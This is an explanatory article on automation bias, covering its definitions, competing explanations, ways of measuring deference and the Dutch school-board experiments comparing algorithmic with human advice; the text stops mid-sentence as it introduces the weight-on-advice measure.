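# Automation bias in the use of algorithmic advice and the conditions that shape it

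## What automation bias is and why people might defer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, or even when the available evidence contradicts it. It can arise wherever software gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Researchers call such software a decision support system. Doctors use these systems to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and companies to sort job applications. The person is there partly as a safeguard against bad advice, but provides little protection if they accept whatever the software recommends.

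A recruiter, for example, must pick five of ten applicants for head of marketing, using a dashboard that shows a percentage beside each name for how well that person fits the job. One applicant holds a Magister, an Austrian university degree that the software does not recognise, so their percentage is too low. The overview page does not show the mistake. The recruiter could find it by clicking on the applicant's name and reading about their education, but could also take the five highest percentages and finish in a minute. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, planted this error in a mock dashboard for a laboratory experiment at the University of Graz.

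### Where the term comes from

The concept grew out of research on airline cockpits in the 1990s. The aviation industry had introduced computers largely to reduce human error, but psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka found that the computers also made new kinds of error possible. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, three quarters did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

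Mosier's group defined automation bias in 1998 as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition covers two kinds of error, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong automated directive, either without verifying it or despite contrary signs. For example, a pilot might follow a wrong directive to shut down the healthy engine. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a pilot might not notice that the aircraft is drifting from its altitude because the autopilot gave no alert.

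A recruiter can make either error. Rejecting the Magister holder because of the low percentage is a commission error. If the software is meant to flag anyone who lacks a required qualification but misses one such applicant, a recruiter who sees no flag and invites that person makes an omission error.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following bad advice shows automation bias only if the person also had contrary evidence within reach. For example, a pilot who obeys a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. They count evidence as within reach if someone trained for the role and making their best effort could recognise it as contradictory. This excludes evidence that exists in the system but that workload or poor design makes inaccessible in practice.

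This condition is hard to apply. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves list among the harms of automation bias the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war and killed three aircrew. Yet Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that they admitted to a lack of training. On a strict reading of the definition, that sounds more like an impossible job than a biased operator. The same doubt applies to any office where people have a few seconds per case, because what looks like blind trust may be the only way to finish the work.

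### Neighbouring terms

Deference is broader than automation bias and means deciding as the advice recommends, for good or bad reasons. Much deference is sensible. If a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check in a reasonable time, following it is the better policy, as Jovchevski and colleagues say. Researchers who study trust in machines call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. Automation bias involves trusting the system more than that.

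The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. It typically appears after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and it can persist even when the algorithm still does better than they do. A recruiter who catches the dashboard misreading a degree and ignores every score from then on may make worse hires than a colleague who never checked it for mistakes.

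Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Automation bias concerns what people fail to do with the evidence, and it can occur without algorithm appreciation. For example, someone may accept a colleague's wrong recommendation just as readily as a computer's. That person over-relies on advice, but there is no source effect, meaning no difference in deference between the same advice from an algorithm and from a human. Whether a source effect exists is an empirical question, and answering it requires a comparison group that receives the same advice from a human.

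Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role. Complacency usually refers to monitoring, where people detect fewer malfunctions when an automated system runs a process than when they control it by hand. Automation bias usually refers to decisions on which the system has given advice. In practice, no longer monitoring a system may be much the same as no longer checking its advice.

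Finally, some people defer to systems they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors who hesitate to depart from NarxCare, which scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, because they fear it will mark them as overprescribers. They attribute these cases to institutional incentives, not automation bias. The result is the same for the applicant or patient, but a remedy aimed at inattention would not address the cause.

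### Weak and strong forms

The older definitions combine two different cases, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the advice without looking at the evidence. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence, sees that it contradicts the advice, and follows the advice anyway. In the recruitment example, a recruiter with weak automation bias never opens the applicant's page. A recruiter with the strong form opens it, reads "Magister", knows what the title means, and still leaves the applicant at the bottom because the percentage is low.

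In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

An example of the strong form of automation bias comes from pathology. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved the result in 29 cases and worsened it in 38, which is about 7% of all assisted estimates.

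A sceptic can object that these experts were just unsure of themselves. Deferring is rational for someone who doubts their own estimate and has been well served by the system, so there would be no bias to explain. The strong form would then cover only people who follow advice they are confident is wrong, and it is not obvious that many such people exist. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, regardless of the user's confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not confident. An AI tool rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's data contain too few people with that kind of income, but defers anyway, citing good past experience with the tool.

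The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the score in this case. It is less convincing for the pathologists. Switching to the AI's estimate made things worse only slightly more often than it made them better (38 times versus 29), and an expert looking at a single sample could hardly have known which would happen. Calling the bad switches biased and the good ones sensible judges the decisions by their outcomes.

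Better evidence for the strong form comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Players studied a stranger's past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. Many players who received the AI-labelled advice therefore dropped a clear view they had formed from the stranger's past choices.

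### Four explanations and what they predict

Researchers have offered several reasons why people defer when they should not. More than one may apply to the same person, but they lead to different expectations about when the problem will be worst.

People may defer to save effort, since they tend to spend as little thought as a decision allows and accepting a recommendation is easier than looking things up. On this account, the recruiter can defer without believing anything special about the software, simply because a percentage is already on the screen and the applicant's education is on another page. Deference should therefore increase as checking takes more effort, and decrease when the contrary evidence is in plain view.

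Skitka's report directly tests that last prediction. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. They answered 18 versions of the question, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average score was 0.01. Students went with whichever source was more reliable and split evenly when the two were equal. Car and nuclear power scenarios, given to other students, produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

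Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they cut the analysis short, not because they see the other evidence and discount it. This is encouraging, since it is easier to show people information than to change how they interpret it. But the students had both readings on the page with a reliability figure for each, which hardly anyone has at work. The experiments show that people can weigh a computer's advice fairly against other evidence when someone has already gathered that evidence for them, though the trust game suggests that even then they do not always do so.

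In the scenarios, when one source pointed to acting and the other to doing nothing, students tended to follow the one that pointed to acting, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This tendency was strongest when acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. Automated aids mostly recommend action, so part of what looks like trust in machines may be a preference for acting.

One explanation is that people defer because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. This belief may come from the system's reputation or from good experience with it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. An explanation of why the aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even after they learned that it had made twice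 as many errors as they had.

If people defer because they believe the system is right, they should defer most to systems that are usually right, since they trust those systems most and rarely see them fail. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, because a better system makes fewer mistakes but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Visible errors should reduce deference and may even make people averse to the system's advice.

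People probably defer for different reasons depending on how easy the information is to get. Jovchevski and colleagues interpret Skitka and colleagues as finding that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all the relevant data were easy to see, while attention and effort mattered more when information was harder to obtain. So a recruiter who has the full file open and still sides with the score is more likely to be trusting the software, while one who never opens the file is more likely to be saving time.

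People tend to try less hard when they share a task than when they work alone, and the same may be true when they share it with a computer. Cummings suggests that responsibility can pass "not only to the group, but also to the computer". She calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets users distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. She develops the idea mainly for weapons that operators launch from far away, and draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, against 35% when the person was out of sight. The experiments are only an analogy, since no computer gave the orders, but a recruiter who sees job candidates as percentages is also at some distance from them.

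Skitka's questionnaire data fit this account, though they cannot settle it. After a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, 39 participants rated how far the aid had let them off-load responsibility. That rating correlated at 0.44 with their omission errors and at 0.66 with their commission errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59. However, participants who had made many errors may have shifted responsibility to the aid afterwards to excuse them.

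On this account, people should defer less when they must answer for the result, and in one set of flight simulations, participants who had to justify their performance did make fewer errors. The Canadian judges and lawyers were accountable too, but for them the safest course was to have used the tool. Accountability should therefore reduce blind deference when people must answer for the quality of their reasoning, and increase it when they must answer for departing from the recommendation.

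**Motivated reasoning** differs from the explanations so far because it depends on the content of the advice. People accept information more easily when it agrees with what they already think, and they may treat algorithmic advice the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" to mean adopting algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

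If this explanation is right, people will defer to advice that suits a prior belief and resist advice that does not, even when the system is equally reliable and the advice equally easy to check. A recruiter with a low opinion of foreign-sounding degrees would accept the Magister holder's poor score at once but double-check a good one. Agreement with one's own view can still be a reasonable basis for accepting advice. When an experienced officer and a system reach the same conclusion separately, the officer has some reason to be more confident in it. Relying on agreement becomes a problem when the prior belief is a prejudice, or when people treat agreement as a signal to stop checking.

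### Quick and careful processing

Kupfer and colleagues explain automation bias with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, published by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1986, which concerns how likely people are to think through, or "elaborate" on, the information they receive. On the peripheral route, people process information quickly and uncritically, relying on surface cues such as whether the source seems credible. On the central route, they work through the content systematically. Time pressure and scarce or ambiguous information make the peripheral route more likely. People are more likely to take the central route when they have enough time and a personal interest in the matter.

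Automation bias, in these terms, is peripheral processing of a recommendation. The recruiter treats the percentage as a cue and never considers the candidate's degree. Most of the separate explanations then become conditions that steer people towards one route or the other, and Kupfer and colleagues base their experiment on three of them. A warning that the system makes errors should make it less credible, so that people examine its advice more closely. A reminder that the decision is theirs should motivate them to do so. The display also matters, because a single matching score encourages a quick decision, while separate ratings for education, abilities and personality give the recruiter more to think about. They expect the warning, the reminder and the separate ratings each to increase checking and, through it, improve choices.

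The model explains the weak form of the bias better than the strong one. It can account for a recruiter who does not check the file, but one who reads the whole file and then follows a wrong score seems to have taken the central route and still made a mistake. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes check the necessary information and still follow incorrect advice. The effects of time pressure do not quite fit the model either. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts defer to wrong AI estimates more often, although those who did defer lost more accuracy when they were short of time. Careful processing can also be biased, since a person can work hard on a file to find reasons for the conclusion he or she started with.

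## How deference is measured and what each comparison can show

The claim that people followed an algorithm can mean that they decided differently than they would have without advice, gave the advice extra weight because it came from an algorithm, followed it when it was wrong, or followed it more under some working conditions than others. Each of these claims needs its own comparison, and a comparison that tests one often shows little about the rest.

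### One example, four comparisons

Suppose a company tests its recruiters (the company and its numbers are fictional). Each recruiter decides whether to invite or reject one applicant. Half of them see a qualified applicant whose qualifications only become clear on the second page of the file, and the other half see an unqualified applicant. Some recruiters decide without advice. Others read a recommendation to reject, either from software or from an experienced colleague, in the same words. A final group reads the software's recommendation with the second page of the file already open beside it.

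| What the recruiter sees | Share who reject a qualified applicant (advice is wrong) | Share who reject an unqualified applicant (advice is right) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10% | 70% |
| Software advises rejection | 40% | 90% |
| Colleague advises rejection | 40% | 90% |
| Software advises rejection, second page already open | 15% | 90% |

Compared with no advice, software advice raises the rate of wrong rejections from 10% to 40% and the rate of correct rejections from 70% to 90%. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the software is right. If nine in ten of its recommendations to reject are right, every 100 recommendations lead to 18 extra correct rejections and 3 extra wrong ones. If fewer than six in ten are right, the software does more harm than good, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

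The source effect is zero because recruiters follow the software and the colleague equally often. Over-reliance is still high, with 40% following the wrong advice. Without advice, 10% would have rejected this applicant, so the advice accounts for 30 percentage points. Under-reliance is lower, with 10% rejecting correct advice. Opening the second page for the recruiters cuts wrong rejections from 40% to 15%. This is a contextual effect because only the working conditions change, while the software and its advice stay the same.

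Four in ten of the company's recruiters turn away a qualified applicant on bad advice. If the company had compared only the software with the colleague, it would have found no difference and might have decided that its recruiters were not prone to automation bias.

A clear source effect can also occur with only mild over-reliance. At a second fictional company, 4% of recruiters reject the qualified applicant without advice, 4% do so when a colleague wrongly recommends rejection, and 12% do so when the software gives the same advice. The rejection rate is three times as high with the software's advice as with the colleague's, but 88% of recruiters advised by the software still make the right decision.

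### The comparisons in real experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared advice with no advice. Engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and diagnosed its faults, most of them with an automated aid that suggested a diagnosis. After a long run of correct suggestions, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students who had the aid followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. On the other faults, students with the aid were right almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those without it. This design cannot show whether the students would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

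*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* raises the same objection to earlier experiments on risk scores for defendants in the United States. Those experiments compared the score only with no advice, not with an equivalent score from a human expert.

A medical experiment did compare the two sources, and its results were much like those for the first fictional company. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses, while the quality of the advice made a large difference. About 42%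 of the internal and emergency physicians, and 28% of the radiologists, misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with inaccurate advice. The experiment had no group without advice, and some of the X-rays were difficult, so some of these physicians would probably have misread them unaided.

To isolate the effect of the adviser's label, researchers have to keep the advice the same under both labels, which is harder when the adviser can talk. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with either a chatbot or another person. They trusted the chatbot 83% of the time and the human 65% of the time. But the chatbot and the human wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect how well each argued rather than what people think of AI.

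One way around this is to vary the label and the content separately. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) did so by showing advice with its true source, a false source or no source. Participants rated expert advice above AI advice on eight of ten scales, but showing the true source had a clear effect of its own on only one, how well the advice fitted the person's situation. The content therefore affected ratings more than the label did. Ratings can differ from decisions, however. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it just as much.

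Jones and colleagues also show that context can affect deference. They told some participants the right answer after each conversation with the chatbot. A chatbot with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded 21% of these participants and 48% of those who got no feedback. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been right did no better, persuading 38%. Participants could tell the two chatbots apart only when they were told the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the task, the interface and accountability as other conditions that appear to affect how large automation bias is and how long it lasts.

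### Counting who followed the advice

The simplest measure is the **adherence rate**, the share of decisions that match the advice. It includes decisions people would have made without the advice, and it rises whether they follow good advice or bad. A high adherence rate alone therefore doesn't show whether people are using the advice sensibly.

Researchers often report differences in adherence as an **odds ratio**. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the first of the three Dutch experiments, 11.9% of participants followed a human expert's score, and the odds ratio for the algorithm was 0.96. To turn this back into a percentage:

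1. The odds of following the human expert are 0.119 ÷ 0.881 = 0.135.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds of following the algorithm: 0.135 × 0.96 = 0.130.
3. Dividing by one plus the odds gives the share: 0.130 ÷ 1.130 = 11.5%.

The same steps convert the 95% confidence interval, 0.58 to 1.58, into a range of 7.3% to 17.6% of people following the algorithm. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a drop of almost five percentage points to a rise of almost six.

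An odds ratio can mislead when it is reported without the starting percentage. At the second fictional company, the rise from 4% to 12% gives an odds ratio of about 3.3. Starting from 40%, the same ratio would mean a rise to about 69%. An odds ratio also doesn't show whether the advice was good.

Many researchers let participants answer first, show them the advice, and then let them answer again, so that they can count changes of mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Two measures use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person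 keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The older way of counting over-reliance is cruder because it includes cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it, even though the advice did not change the decision. The newer pair of measures leaves these cases out, so it misses any in which bad advice may have stopped someone from noticing their own mistake.

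The two-step design may understate over-reliance in offices where the score is the first thing on the screen. People who have written down an answer may be slower to give it up, and they have already looked at the case before seeing the advice. Much real software shows its recommendation straight away. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing a case themselves, whereas a system that gives its recommendation first could lead them to look for evidence that it is right.

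The most informative measures are the **rate of following wrong advice** and the **rate of rejecting right advice**, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override". Both rates depend heavily on which trials are counted in the denominator. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 young people from nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could revise their answers after receiving advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst. In the main results, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the young people did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice only, the estimates roughly double, to 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as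 age, sex and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this rate probably does not reflect strong algorithm aversion. They count people as following advice only if they switch to it, and, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

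All of these rates miss omission errors, because people can't follow or reject a warning the system never gave. To measure those errors, researchers have to include problems that the system fails to flag and record who finds them. The West Point experiment could not measure them because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### Counting how much people checked

**Verification intensity** measures how much people check before they decide. In the Graz experiment, *Check the box!*, it consisted of the time spent, clicks made and pages visited at each level of the dashboard. On the pages that held the evidence about each applicant, these measures had correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 with the number of suitable applicants chosen. People who checked more tended to choose better, but squaring the correlations shows that each measure accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation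 in that number. The link may also exist because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

A person who opens few readings can still make the right decision. Manzey and colleagues worked out beforehand which readings students needed to open to confirm or rule out each diagnosis, and recorded what share of those each student opened. Over time, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. Counting clicks alone would have made them look increasingly careless when they were becoming more efficient.

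A person can also click through many readings and still make a bad decision. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the aid's mistake and asked students what they had seen. Of the eleven who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the essential readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid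 anyway. The numbers are small, but they suggest that click records alone make the strong form of automation bias look more common than it is, because people can open a reading without taking it in.

### Evidence on the screen and evidence behind a click

Which form of the bias an experiment tests depends largely on whether participants have to look for the contrary evidence. In the Dutch experiments, participants saw a single table that gave each teacher a numerical score and a short written evaluation, and the two disagreed about who was weakest. Anyone who read the table and still followed the score had therefore set the written evaluation aside, so the experiments test the strong form. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc chose this design deliberately, arguing that earlier studies without contradictory evidence were poorly suited to studying automation bias.

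In Graz, by contrast, someone who stayed on the overview page never met the contrary evidence at all. This mainly tests the weak form.

A low adherence rate when the evidence is in plain view is therefore a poor guide to what people do when it is one click away. With the same software, the fictional recruiters rejected the qualified applicant 15% of the time when the evidence was in plain view and 40% of the time when it was one click away. A table that puts an objection beside the score may also prompt people to weigh the two, a prompt that office software seldom gives.

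Participants sometimes also lack the evidence they need to check the advice. In the harder rounds at West Point, one of the three features that distinguished friendly from hostile aircraft was completely covered, so Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out when they counted automation bias.

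## The Dutch survey experiments on algorithmic and human advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow doubtful advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human expert. They ran the same basic experiment three times in the Netherlands, twice with citizens and once with civil servants. Citizens followed the doubtful advice about equally often from either source, while civil servants followed it less often when it came from an algorithm.

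### The school-board decision

Each participant imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting their performance. One teacher had the lowest score, another had the worst evaluation, and the third had neither.

Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. Following the advice meant dropping the teacher with the lowest score. The source effect is any difference in how often the two groups did this.

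Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow the algorithm more often than the consultants, which would indicate automation bias. They also expected selective adherence, meaning that people would drop the lowest-scoring teacher more often if that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Finally, they expected the stereotype to matter more when the score came from an algorithm. Algorithms have a reputation for neutrality, so an algorithm's score could give people a respectable excuse for a decision they were already inclined to make.

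Following the score may not have been a mistake. Suppose 95% accuracy means that the weakest teacher gets the lowest score 95 times out of 100, and that in the other five cases the weakest teacher is the one with the poor evaluation. Before reading the evaluations, a board member should then put the odds that the score is right at 19 to 1. Few written evaluations are reliable enough to overturn those odds, because they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to come out this way if the score were wrong as if it were right.

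Yet at least three quarters of the citizens sided with the written evaluation. They may not have believed the 95%, or they may have thought that a number is no basis for ending someone's job. Both views are defensible, especially for a public employer, which usually has to give reasons for a dismissal. The task therefore has no agreed right answer. The experiment still allows a clean comparison between the two sources, but the share of people who followed the score can't be treated as an error rate.

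### Citizens and the source of the score

In study 1, with 605 citizens, the algorithm and the consultants had almost the same influence. Study 2 repeated the comparison with 904 citizens. Combining the two studies gives an odds ratio of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). The combined percentage for the algorithm in the table follows from that ratio.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio |
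|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens (study 1) | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 |
| 1,509 citizens (studies 1 and 2 combined) | about 11% | 10.5% | 1.07 |
| 1,345 civil servants (study 3) | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 |

Since 10.5% of citizens followed the consultants, the combined interval implies that roughly 8% to 15% would follow the algorithm. In a thousand decisions with a doubtful score, calling the source an algorithm could lead to anywhere from about 20 fewer to about 40 more people following it. The results rule out a doubling in the number who follow the advice but not a rise of two fifths, which would matter to a ministry that makes thousands of such decisions.

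Detecting a modest change in such a rare choice takes a very large sample. A study would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The two citizen studies together had around 750 people in each group.

A more basic problem is that nobody saw the table without a score. Some people would have dropped the lowest-scoring teacher anyway, because of how they read the evaluations or because they clicked carelessly, so we can't tell how much of the 11% is due to the score.

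The number of people who dropped the third teacher, whom neither the score nor the evaluation put last, gives a rough measure of careless answers. In some groups, barely more people followed the score than dropped this teacher. If careless answers were split equally between the two less popular choices, the score changed hardly any decisions in those groups. The measure is imperfect, since the wording of the evaluations may have made one of those two teachers look weaker than the other. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent deference to the score was careless answering.

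The lack of a source effect is also harder to interpret because people who were not responding to the score cannot have been responding to its author either. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 11 drop the lowest-scoring teacher, nine by accident and two because of the score. If the algorithm's name doubled the number swayed by the score from two to four, the total would rise only from 11 to 13, which samples of this size would probably miss. The citizen studies are therefore good evidence that an algorithm's name does not make large numbers of people abandon a written evaluation they can see, but weak evidence about the few who are inclined to defer.

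The task also gave people little reason to defer, because a table of three teachers takes almost no effort to read. A board member with 60 teachers and a separate file on each would have more reason to defer, even with the same software and the same 95% figure.

### The Moroccan-Dutch teacher

Study 2 also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a Moroccan-Dutch name and others a Dutch one, while the rest of the table stayed the same. When the name was Moroccan-Dutch, 12.3% of participants dropped the teacher, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly 56 people and 39 people, respectively.

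This result is statistically significant only under a one-sided test. The two-sided p-value was 0.083, meaning that if the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about eight times in a hundred. The usual cut-off is five in a hundred. The one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted, was 0.042, just under the cut-off. A one-sided test is legitimate if a gap in the opposite direction would have no meaning for the theory, or if nobody seriously expects one. Study 3 later produced such a gap, so the two-sided figure is safer to use.

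The figures for the algorithm alone give little support to the idea that an algorithm makes selective adherence worse. Among people who saw an algorithm's score, 11.6% dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 10.6% the Dutch one, a gap of one percentage point. The gap in the whole sample must therefore have come mostly from people who saw the consultants' score. If the groups were equal in size, about 13% of those people dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and about 6.6% the Dutch one.

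This is the opposite of what the third hypothesis predicted, but the evidence is too weak to build a theory on. Each of the four groups had only about 225 people, so the gap amounts to about 14 people when the advice came from consultants and two when it came from the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the sources. The safest reading of study 2 is that it provides weak evidence that a stereotype affected the decision, and none that the algorithm was responsible.

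Plain discrimination could also explain the gap in study 2. This explanation is simpler, and the design cannot rule it out, because the Moroccan-Dutch name always appeared beside the lowest score. If about four in every hundred participants would drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the table contained, the experiment would wrongly count them all as adhering to the score, and the result would be a similar gap.

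To test whether the advice contributes to the discrimination, a researcher could give the minority name to the third teacher in some versions of the table, or remove the scores. If participants still dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more often, they would be discriminating with or without the advice. If the gap appeared only beside a low score, the advice would be contributing to it. The outcome for the teacher is the same either way, but the difference matters to the school board because it determines whether withdrawing the score would help. It would help if people used the score as cover for a prejudice they would otherwise have held back, but not if they acted on the prejudice regardless.

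### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

Study 3 gave the same kind of decision to 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the people the theory is about. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The civil servants followed the score less often than the citizens had, and both differences were the opposite of what was expected. The algorithm's advice was followed by 4.8% and the consultants' advice by 8.6% (odds ratio 0.54), or roughly 32 and 58 people if the groups were equal in size. When the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name, 5.0% dropped that teacher, compared with 8.3% when the name was Dutch.

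The second of these reversals has at least as much statistical support as the result it reverses. Assuming groups of equal size, the gap in study 3 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with about 1.8 in study 2. (A standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance, and two is the usual threshold for statistical significance.) Anyone who counts study 2 as evidence that people hold minorities to a harsher standard should also count study 3 as evidence that these civil servants did the opposite.

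The low figure for the algorithm also helps with the missing baseline. If careless clicking was equally common in both groups, it can account for at most 4.8% of the civil servants in each, the total under the algorithm. The other 3.8 points of the 8.6% under the consultants must then be due to the consultants' name. So the experiment could detect a source effect, at least one that ran against the algorithm.

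It is unclear whether the civil servants who ignored the algorithm showed algorithm aversion. Nobody knows which teacher was the weakest, so it is impossible to tell whether ignoring the algorithm led to better or worse decisions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mainly credit the scandal, which they think made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. Civil servants who were unfamiliar with the government's use of algorithms showed no significant gap between the algorithm and the consultants. The wariness therefore seems to have come mainly from people who knew something about such systems, as one would expect if they had the scandal in mind. This is not strong evidence, though, because a real gap can easily lose its significance in a subgroup, which is smaller than the whole sample, and people who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues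 in their jobs or education.

The researchers also consider social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The civil servants read about an algorithm and a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name only months after a national scandal over algorithms and ethnic discrimination, so they may well have guessed the survey's purpose. This would explain why they treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more favourably than the Dutch one, whereas greater care alone should have led them to treat the two alike. If social desirability is the reason, the survey is weak evidence of what the same people would do on an ordinary working day.

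The researchers' remaining explanation is professional training. Civil servants learn to weigh a file and justify a decision, which could explain why they followed the score less often from either source. Training alone does not explain why they trusted consultants more than an algorithm.

All three explanations may be partly right, and the data cannot separate them because both the kind of participant and the public mood changed between the citizen studies and study 3. Surveying a group of citizens at the same time as the civil servants would have shown how much of the difference was due to the scandal. So would repeating study 3 with civil servants some years later, when fewer would connect the task with the news.

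### Experiments that found more weight for algorithms

The Dutch results are in some tension with a well-known set of experiments from the United States. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice under different labels and repeatedly found that participants gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Their measure, called weight on advice, works with numerical estimates. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and estimates again. The measure is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

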